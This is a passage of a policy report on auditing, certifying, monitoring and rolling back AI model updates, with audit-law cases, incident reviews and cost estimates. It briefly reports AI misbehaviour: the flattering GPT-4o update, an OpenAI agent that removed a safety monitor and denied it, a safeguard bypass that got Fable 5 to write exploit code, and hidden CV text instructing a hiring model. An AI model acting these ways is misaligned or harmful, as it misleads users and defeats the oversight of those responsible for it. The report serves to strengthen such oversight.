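Each claim can be supported, unresolved or failed. In the legal-research example in *When benchmark inferences do not compose*, a law firm accepts serious defects in at most 3% of reviewed memos and tests 200. If one memo is defective, the 95% upper limit on the defect rate is 2.35%, so the evidence supports the claim that the rate is at most 3%. If two are defective, the upper limit is 3.11% and the claim is unresolved. If 18 are defective, even the lower limit is 5.9%, so the claim has failed. The operator shouldn't treat an unresolved claim as a pass, and should test more cases, stay on the old version while it can, or release the new one with tighter limits on its use.

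Good results on minor rules shouldn't offset a serious failure. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, suggest putting a price on ordinary errors, such as a mistaken refund, but setting separate hard limits on severe harms. Under that approach, better homework explanations could never compensate for an answer that encourages self-harm.

If a new version is tested on ten rules, and the tests are independent with 80% power each, a version exactly as good as the old one has only an 11% chance of passing all ten. Raising the power of each test to 98% lifts that chance to 82%, but requires about 5,500 paired cases per rule if 1% of outcomes change.

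The table shows the estimated quarterly cost for ten rules. Each has 4,500 fixed cases and 1,000 fresh ones, and both versions answer the fresh cases. The grading price is Li's figure of $0.00156 per call, multiplied by ten because the app's conversations are longer. The other figures are assumptions, including $100 an hour for staff.

| Task | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Generate answers | 65,000 at 2 cents | $1,300 |
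| Grade them with an AI judge | 65,000 at 1.56 cents | $1,000 |
| Check the judge against human grades | 2,000 gradings | $30 |
| Experts check fresh cases drafted by AI | 10,000 at one minute | $16,700 |
| Experts review graded answers | 7,300 at four minutes | $48,700 |
| Analyse the results and decide | 80 hours | $8,000 |
| **Total** | | **About $76,000** |

Staff account for 97% of the total. The expert review includes 600 randomly chosen passes per rule, because showing that fewer than 0.5% of the judge's passes are wrong requires finding no failures among 600. If experts graded all 65,000 answers instead, that alone would cost about $433,000. Preparing the fixed cases would add a one-time cost of roughly $75,000, at the same minute per case.

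Cutting the number of automated cases would therefore save very little. Sorting the claims properly saves much more, since an update that affects three of the ten rules needs less than a third of the expert time. Operators of similar apps could also share the cost of fresh cases, as long as nobody who tunes the apps has access to those cases.

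## Setting how long an audit stays valid

An operator that re-tests its own app knows which version it tested and when, but outsiders such as regulators and customers usually have only an auditor's report, and they need to know when to stop relying on it. A law or contract can make an audit valid for a fixed period, or only until the model changes. It can also keep the audit valid for as long as continuous automated checks and a periodic review find no problems.

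### How much of the year an annual audit covers

Suppose a developer releases a new model every 13 weeks and an auditor needs six weeks to examine one. If the auditor starts on release day, the report comes out seven weeks before the developer replaces the model. An annual audit therefore describes the current model for seven weeks of the year.

| Arrangement | Weeks of the year in which a report describes the model in use |
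|---|---|
| One six-week audit a year, begun at release | 7 |
| The same, with a release every ten weeks | 4 |
| One two-week audit a year, begun at release | 11 |
| A six-week audit of every release, begun at release | 28 |
| A six-week audit of every release, finished by launch day | 52 |
| One six-week audit a year of a snapshot that the customer keeps all year | 46 |

Cutting the audit to two weeks adds only four weeks of coverage, whereas auditing every release adds 21. Finishing by launch day would close the gap, but only if the developer launches the version the auditor examined. OpenAI's last-minute changes to GPT-6.2 suggest auditors can't count on this. A yearly audit works much better for a customer that keeps one snapshot, although the provider could still change a filter between audits.

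If an audit expires when the model changes, people can't use it to justify relying on a newer model. Facchini's results support this rule, since every newer model in that study had a different pattern of preferences from the one before it. But if each six-week audit starts at release, there will be no valid audit for 24 weeks of the year. The rule also depends on somebody reporting the change. Continuous checks can catch unreported changes, but only in the behaviour they measure.

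### New York City's yearly bias audit

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the previous year. Mayuga (2025) described this rule to the city council on behalf of the agency that enforces it, in *Impact of Automation on the New York City Workforce*. An independent auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex and race, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a very low one can still comply.

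Few employers have published audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports 19 in the law's first six months. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for hundreds of hours and had found 44 audit reports by November 2024, including reports from about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so a missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke it, a problem that gives *Null Compliance* (2024) its title.

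Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 but 2024 follow-ups for only 13. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool, or posted the new report where the researchers didn't find it. Several follow-ups appeared to reuse data from the same period as the first audit. The reports also lacked version numbers, which made it hard to tell whether a changed ratio came from a different tool or different applicants. Employers and auditors often posted the new report at the old web address, overwriting the previous one.

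Some audits had little connection with the tool's real effects even when they were new. The law allows invented test data if there isn't enough real data, and at least one auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer may publish an audit that includes none of its own applicants.

New York's State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City staff had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Operators at the city's hotline misrouted 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made about hiring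 tools. The city agency that enforces the law has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

Most of these failures come from weak enforcement and loose drafting, so they aren't strong evidence against a yearly interval. But a city that struggles to check whether employers renewed an audit by a known date would find it even harder to notice an unannounced change of model. Any rule that makes an audit expire when the tool changes would need the version numbers, permanent copies and central public register that Gerchick and colleagues recommend.

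### Auditing a model or auditing its developer

Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires yearly audits of the largest AI developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York have no equivalent. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties and assesses its internal controls. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

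The law doesn't require the auditor to test a model. The developer provides the evidence about each new or substantially modified frontier model. By the time it releases the model, it must publish a transparency report that includes how far outside evaluators took part. If a developer releases four models in a year, the auditor can check whether it published all four reports and followed its own safety framework each time. Such a finding should still apply fairly well after the next release because it concerns how the company works, but it gives a customer much less information about whether the latest model behaves safely.

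The White House accord also focuses on developers' controls. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that each company should have controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment, and an internal team that checks those controls. An external auditor or evaluator then assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee oversees everyone involved. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it morally binding.

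*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies agreed in December to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 but set no date for the auditors to finish. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum standards for the controls, so an auditor who starts on time may have no agreed standard for the first month. What the auditors will examine is also unclear. Under the accord, they are to assess controls, but a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". That could mean testing every model, or it could be a loose description of the same job.

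| Audit | What the auditor examines | Timing | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | A hiring tool's selection rates by sex and race | Within a year of the tool's use | The year apparently keeps running |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer's compliance and internal controls | Every year from 2028 | The developer publishes a transparency report if the model is new or substantially modified |
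| White House accord | Whether the developer's controls work | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026, with no finishing date | The December deadlines don't cover this |

### Different intervals for different claims

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes auditing both the developer and its models, at intervals that depend on how quickly each part changes. Auditors would review slow-changing areas, such as management, safety culture and security, once or twice a year. Training runs, releases and serious incidents would each trigger a separate review. Automated monitoring would run continuously to track the fastest changes, such as those in an API's behaviour or settings, and raise an alert if the system moved outside its certified limits.

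With a release every 13 weeks, each year the auditor would examine the company once or twice and review at least four releases. The release reviews could probably be shorter than a full audit, because the auditor would already know the company's staff, records and testing methods.

Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way users reach the model. It would also define which changes are large enough to require a new review. After such a change, the certificate would carry a warning or a lower status until the auditor had reviewed the system. Brundage and colleagues want developers to tell auditors about changes in advance, and suggest a public tracker of each company's latest audit conclusions. They point to aviation, where an organisation must seek an amended approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the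 requirements.

They acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change should require recertification. Until there is, a certificate that lapses after "any material change" will lead to the same arguments as the EU's definition of substantial modification. Such a certificate also works only if the auditor finds out about the change. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and think the two highest, which would rely least on the company's word, are not yet feasible. For now, a developer that conceals a change may well keep its certificate.

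Several of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems, which would probably gain business from the proposal. New York's experience still supports much of the proposal, including its call for auditors to state exactly what they examined.

### Objections to audits triggered by changes

Auditors might not be able to keep up with releases. OpenAI and Anthropic released 26 general-purpose models between February and November 2026. At six weeks each, the audits would take 156 weeks of work, which four teams could just about manage if the releases were evenly spaced. But the releases were clustered, and eight audits would have been under way at once on 7 October. Brundage and colleagues describe the pool of technical experts as small, and many of them own shares in the companies they would audit.

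Requiring an audit for each smaller change would be a much bigger problem, because OpenAI's configuration codes change so often that a certificate tied to them would almost never be valid. Auditors can avoid this by doing a full audit only for new weights or a new purpose, and using automated tests for routine changes. Even then, they would probably have to limit full audits to the riskiest models until more people can do the work.

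Companies might also split a large update into small ones, or describe a new model as maintenance. Comparing each version with the audited one stops splitting from working, and testing behaviour helps catch mislabelled models. If a review costs $40,000 and inspectors catch one concealed change in 17, roughly the city's record in the Comptroller's comparison, hiding a change saves money on average unless the penalty exceeds $680,000. DLA Piper gives Local Law 144's maximum penalty as $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation would have to last about 15 months to cost that much.

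A company that fears losing its certificate may delay a security fix, which is a good reason not to require approval first. Suppose applicants start hiding text in their CVs that instructs the model to shortlist them. The vendor should be able to add a filter the same day, with the certificate suspended until a test shows that the filter hasn't changed anything else. A vendor could abuse this exception by calling every update a security fix, so it should last only a few days and cover only changes needed for the repair.

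Frequent reviews also take a larger share of a small firm's revenue. Five reviews at $40,000 each would take 10% of the revenue of a vendor that earns $2 million a year, but only 0.02% for one that earns $1 billion. SB 315 avoids much of this problem by applying its audit duty only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A similar exemption would make less sense for hiring tools, because a small vendor's tool can reject as many people as a large one's. Small vendors can reduce the cost by keeping one snapshot for as long as possible, releasing non-urgent changes together and sharing test cases. They would still be at some disadvantage, but protecting applicants may justify it.

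### A certificate for a hiring tool

Suppose a New York retailer uses a vendor's tool to shortlist applicants for entry-level shop jobs. An auditor examines 6,000 recent applications to the retailer, half from men and half from women. The tool shortlisted 40% of the men and 38% of the women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.95, with a 95% interval from 0.89 to 1.01. This supports a claim that the ratio is at least 0.8.

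For a group with 100 applicants and the same 38% rate, the interval would run from 0.74 to 1.22, so the auditor couldn't make that claim. Local Law 144 lets auditors omit impact ratios for groups that make up less than 2% of the data. A better certificate would list those groups and mark their results as unresolved. The limits below are illustrative.

| Clause | Content |
|---|---|
| System | The vendor's tool with one named model snapshot, saved copies of its instructions, filters and settings, and a shortlist cut-off between 65 and 75. The auditor tested every cut-off in that range. |
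| Use | Outside applicants for entry-level shop jobs at this retailer. The certificate covers the tool's shortlist and the recruiters' choice of whom to interview. |
| Finding | The impact ratio for each sex and racial group at both stages, with its 95% interval. The certificate marks any group with too few applicants as unresolved. |
| Ends at once | New model weights, including a redirected model name. A new purpose, such as promotions. A cut-off outside the tested range. A change that the vendor concealed. |
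| Suspended until a check passes | Edited instructions or filters, including urgent security fixes. A failed interim check. A cut in the number of rejected applications that recruiters read. |
| Stays valid | Changes to the login page or other parts that can't affect who gets shortlisted. The vendor logs them. |
| Interim checks | Every week, the tool processes 5,000 saved applications. The check fails if the shortlisting rate of any group with at least 500 of them moves more than two percentage points from the audited result. Every month, the auditor calculates real applicants' impact ratios for the past three months, and the check fails if a group that passed the audit is below 0.8. |
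| Final date | Twelve months after the last application in the audit data |
| Consequences | During a suspension, recruiters read every application that the tool rejects. After the certificate ends, the retailer stops using the tool until it has a new one. |

The certificate also covers the recruiters because a fair shortlist doesn't guarantee fair interviews. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that Local Law 144 leaves open whether an audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision. The expiry date depends on the age of the data, so the vendor can't extend the certificate by putting last year's applications in a new report.

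The monthly check uses three months of applications because one month's results vary too much. With 500 men and 500 women in a month, a tool whose true ratio is 0.95 will usually produce a result between 0.81 and 1.11. Over three months the range narrows to 0.87 to 1.04, so a result below 0.8 is much more likely to mean something has changed. The weekly test of saved applications should catch a sudden change sooner.

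Suppose the auditor issues the certificate in March, and in May the vendor adds the filter against hidden text. The certificate is suspended, and that week's check finds that one group's shortlisting rate has fallen by four points. The filter has also been deleting school names written in Chinese characters. The vendor fixes the filter, the check passes, and the certificate becomes valid again.

In August the model's provider announces that it will retire the snapshot in 60 days. A six-week audit takes 42 of those days, which leaves the vendor 18 to choose a new model, configure the tool and get the auditor started. If the vendor manages this, the new certificate can begin on the day the old one ends. If the vendor had used an alias, the model could have changed without warning, and the retailer would have had to stop using the tool for at least six weeks.

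## Watching a model in use and withdrawing a bad update

The hiring tool's certificate includes weekly and monthly checks because some faults only show up once real people use a new version. OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market after bad test results, but a company whose tests look fine will release its update. It then has to notice any fault the tests missed and decide whether to withdraw the update.

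### How a staged release works

Suppose the homework app's replacement model has passed its re-test. In a staged release, the operator first moves a small random share of students, say 5%, to the new model and leaves the rest on the old one. It compares the two groups over the same week because, if it compared the new model with last month's results, a rise in distress at exam time could look like a fault in the model.

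Releasing an update to a few students first limits the harm it can do, but also makes faults harder to detect. The app has 20,000 conversations a year with signs of risk, or roughly 400 a week, and the first 5% of students will have about 20 of those each week. If the new version omits crisis help 3% of the time, up from 1%, there is a 54% chance that none of the 20 conversations will omit it. Once half the students have the new version, they will have about 200 such conversations a week. An alarm set at six omissions a week would then have a 56% chance of catching the change in the first week and an 80% chance within two. If the rate were still 1%, the alarm would go off about once in 60 weeks.

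The operator should therefore move to the next stage after a set number of relevant conversations, however many days that takes. At the 5% stage, trained staff can also read all 20 relevant conversations each week, which would take far more time at later stages.

The alarm thresholds should depend on how serious the harm is. One answer that encourages self-harm should be enough to stop the release, but if the model starts giving helpline numbers to more people who don't need them, the operator can wait for more data. The operator should set the thresholds beforehand and name somebody who can act on them even at a weekend, because people who have spent months on an update will find reasons to wait.

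The operator has to keep the old version running, with its own instructions and filters, and practise the switch so that it can roll back quickly. After a rollback, it should tell students and schools what went wrong and on which dates, report to any authority that requires it, and investigate. A trained person should contact students who needed crisis help and didn't get it, because a general notice isn't enough for them.

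### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI had several of these steps in place in April 2025, when it released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, before the release, the standard test results generally looked good and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged flattery in the hands-on tests. OpenAI's pre-release checks also included no test for flattery.

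OpenAI trusted the users' reaction over the testers' doubts and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial missed the problem because people often enjoy flattery, so a more flattering model scored better. OpenAI had also started to train the model on users' approval, in the form of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes helped weaken the signal that had kept flattery under control.

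The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's system instructions late that night to reduce the harm, then began a full rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. The first users had the update for about five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

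Monitoring after release worked fairly well, though OpenAI mentions no numerical threshold that would have forced an earlier decision. The company hadn't announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. Within a week, the name GPT-4o referred in turn to the old version, the update, the update with new instructions and the old version again. OpenAI promised afterwards to announce even subtle updates and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the test scores look good.

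### Anthropic's infrastructure faults

In August and early September 2025, some of Claude's answers got worse even though Anthropic hadn't changed the models. The company traced the decline to three separate infrastructure faults. According to The Decoder, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked lower-quality responses too often.

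Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the first fault from 5 August to 4 September, with more requests affected from 29 August. In the worst hour, the fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic opened the incident about four weeks after the fault began, and thanked users whose detailed reports had helped it find the causes.

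User complaints revealed a decline in Claude's performance that Anthropic's own tests had missed. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes Anthropic's explanation that the tests missed it partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. An average score can also hide a fault that affects few requests. Suppose a model normally completes 80% of tasks, but only 60% when a request goes to the wrong server. If 1% of requests are misrouted, the overall rate falls only to 79.8%, and a tester would need about 630,000 tasks from before the fault and as many from after it began to detect the change reliably. If 16% are misrouted, the rate falls to 76.8%, and the tester would need about 2,600 from each period. A tester who records which server handled each request can compare the two groups directly, with about 80 tasks from each.

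A fault that affects a small share of requests can still affect many people. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a summary of Anthropic's technical account, reports that about 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. If 1% of requests were misrouted at random, someone who sent 36 requests would have about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted.

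Anthropic had to correct the routing and undo changes to its servers. Going back to an earlier model wouldn't have helped, so a company needs saved copies of its serving configuration as well as its models. Anthropic also promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that customers use. This would catch misrouting better than testing the model separately, which may never involve the faulty router.

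### The suspension and return of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later on government orders. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department.

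The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited the flaw. This outside testing found a gap that thousands of hours of attempted attacks before the launch had missed.

It is less clear that the gap justified withdrawing the model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that all eight other models Anthropic tested, including the small, older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If so, the suspension kept very little from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but it says the government's letter didn't give specific details of the concern.

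The two sides also had no agreed scale for judging how serious such a bypass is. Anthropic has since proposed one, based on how much the bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easily people can find it and use it. Before a release, when neither is dealing with an emergency, a developer and a regulator could use a scale like this to set the threshold for withdrawal.

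Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after 19 days, with a new filter and the same weights. Anthropic says the filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and government researchers also tested it. But blocking a known technique is weak evidence that the filter will block new ones. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often and sends them to the less capable Opus 4.8.

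Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the model's scores before and after the suspension. Its software engineering score fell from about 65% to 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss came from tasks that involve diagnosing faults in running software, where its score dropped from 69.7% to 50.3%. Its score on professional-services work hardly changed, going from 43.6% to 43.3%. Companies that used Fable 5 to investigate outages probably got a much worse product under the same name, but consultancies may not have noticed a difference.

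Anthropic changed the filters again in August. In the company's tests, the change sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). An auditor who had measured Fable 5's refusals in June would have had to measure them again in July and in August.

Companies that had built products on Fable 5 got no notice of the suspension and had no earlier version of Fable to return to. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so an operator that had already tested its product on Opus 4.8 could have switched the same evening. The homework app's operator should keep a tested backup model, preferably from another provider, so that it can switch as quickly.

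### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Carmakers can send a software fix to millions of cars without anyone visiting a garage. Unlike authorities under the UN rules, US regulators don't approve car designs before sale, so they rely heavily on recalls when a design turns out to be unsafe. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because the controls on Autopilot, which steers and adjusts speed under the driver's supervision, might not prevent misuse. The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse seemed to play a part.

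Tesla fixed the cars with a software update that made five changes, including larger warnings on some models, closer monitoring just after a driver switches Autopilot on, and a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings. About 90% of the cars had the update by Tesla's first quarterly report in 2024, and 98.8% had it by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

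Those figures count installations. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) describes the inquiry NHTSA opened on 25 April 2024 into whether the update worked, after it identified 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Twenty crashes don't prove that the update failed, because it might have prevented many others. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla, in *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), how many miles the cars had driven on Autopilot each week with and without the update. Because some cars received the update later than others, NHTSA could compare crash rates with and without it in the same weeks, although drivers who install updates early may also drive differently.

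NHTSA also found other weaknesses without using crash statistics. One of the five changes was meant to make it more obvious that Autopilot had stopped steering, but it was off by default in cars already on the road. Drivers had to turn it on in a menu and could turn it off again, even while driving. In tests with the camera covered, the agency found no difference between the old and new software in how the driver warnings began. Tesla later changed the sensitivity of the closer monitoring, so anyone judging the fix had to check which version of it a car had.

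AI operators can make the same mistakes. If the homework app's provider offers a better crisis filter that operators have to switch on, many students may never get it. Even if every account has the filter, the operator has to measure how many at-risk students now receive help.

NHTSA doesn't appear to have closed the Autopilot inquiry by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening it. In June, it closed an inquiry into power steering failures after Tesla had sent a remote fix to about 376,000 cars (Quartz, 2026). Engineers can test a steering motor much more easily than they can test whether drivers are paying attention. Most behavioural rules for AI resemble the Autopilot case because the result depends on how people use the system.

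NHTSA now investigates updates too. In March, NHTSA (2026) stepped up another Tesla inquiry to examine how well an update helps the car detect when its view is poor, which cars can run the update and how many have it so far.

### When a developer has to report an incident

California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act will set a general deadline of 72 hours. The California law counts four kinds of event:

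- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, leads to actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

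New York's definition closely follows California's. Probably none of the three AI cases above would have qualified, nor would a homework app's failure to offer crisis help to a suicidal student. The OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied it comes closer to the fourth kind, but the company would have had to report it only if it also showed a higher catastrophic risk. The EU's Code of Practice has a broader duty for the most capable models. Its signatories report a death linked to a model within ten days and serious harm to physical or mental health within 15.

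Even a 72-hour deadline is too slow to stop many bad updates. If flattery had been reportable and the 72 hours had started on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's report would have been due on Wednesday, the day after the rollback finished. The 72 hours also start only when the developer discovers the problem, so the deadline wouldn't have exposed Anthropic's faults any sooner during the weeks they went unnoticed. A prompt report still helps investigators, who can ask the company to preserve evidence before it deletes anything.

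### What rollback can't undo

A deployer can return to an old version of a model only if the developer still runs it. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that Anthropic retires older models because the cost and complexity of offering models grow roughly in proportion to their number. A deployer that finds a slow-developing fault a year after an upgrade may therefore have no earlier version to return to.

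The old version may also be less secure. If Anthropic had restored Fable 5's June filter in response to complaints about blocked programming requests, it would have reopened the gap that Amazon found. A company in this position usually has to limit what the new version can do while repairing it.

People may also have changed their habits since the update. Suppose a new version of the hospital assistant alerts nurses earlier, so they stop phoning every patient on the third day after surgery. If the vendor rolls back in October, patients get the old, slower alerts without the phone calls that used to make up for them. Before restoring a version that was safe in June, the vendor should check what else has changed at the hospital.

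Rolling back the model doesn't remove what the faulty version wrote. A student may return to a conversation in which the app agreed that nobody would miss them, and the restored model will read that exchange before it answers. In AISI's experiments with the Mythos 5 incident, models that rarely began an attack often continued one already under way, which suggests that the earlier exchange could affect the restored model's answer. The operator should close the affected conversations and delete any memories saved during the faulty period, after saving a protected copy for investigators.

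Investigators need both the faulty version and the one before it so they can run the same conversation on each. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. This promise makes later investigations possible, but it covers only the weights and doesn't give outsiders access to them. Nobody could reproduce the faults of August 2025 from the weights alone, because the errors were in the serving systems.

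Conversation records are harder to preserve because they contain private information. Anthropic's privacy controls limited its engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, which made the 2025 faults harder to investigate, according to a passage Willison also quotes. For Fable 5, Anthropic keeps customer data for 30 days to study attacks on the safeguards. If the same period had applied in 2025, the first affected conversations, from 5 August, would have been due for deletion on 4 September, the day Anthropic fixed the fault.

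A sensible rule would suspend deletion of the affected conversations as soon as an alarm goes off, and let only named investigators read them. The provider would also keep a working copy of the faulty version, with its filters and serving software, until the investigation closed, which could be long after customers lost access to it. NHTSA's Autopilot inquiry has already lasted more than twice as long as Claude Sonnet 4.5 was on sale, and Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) describes another inquiry that took about four years.
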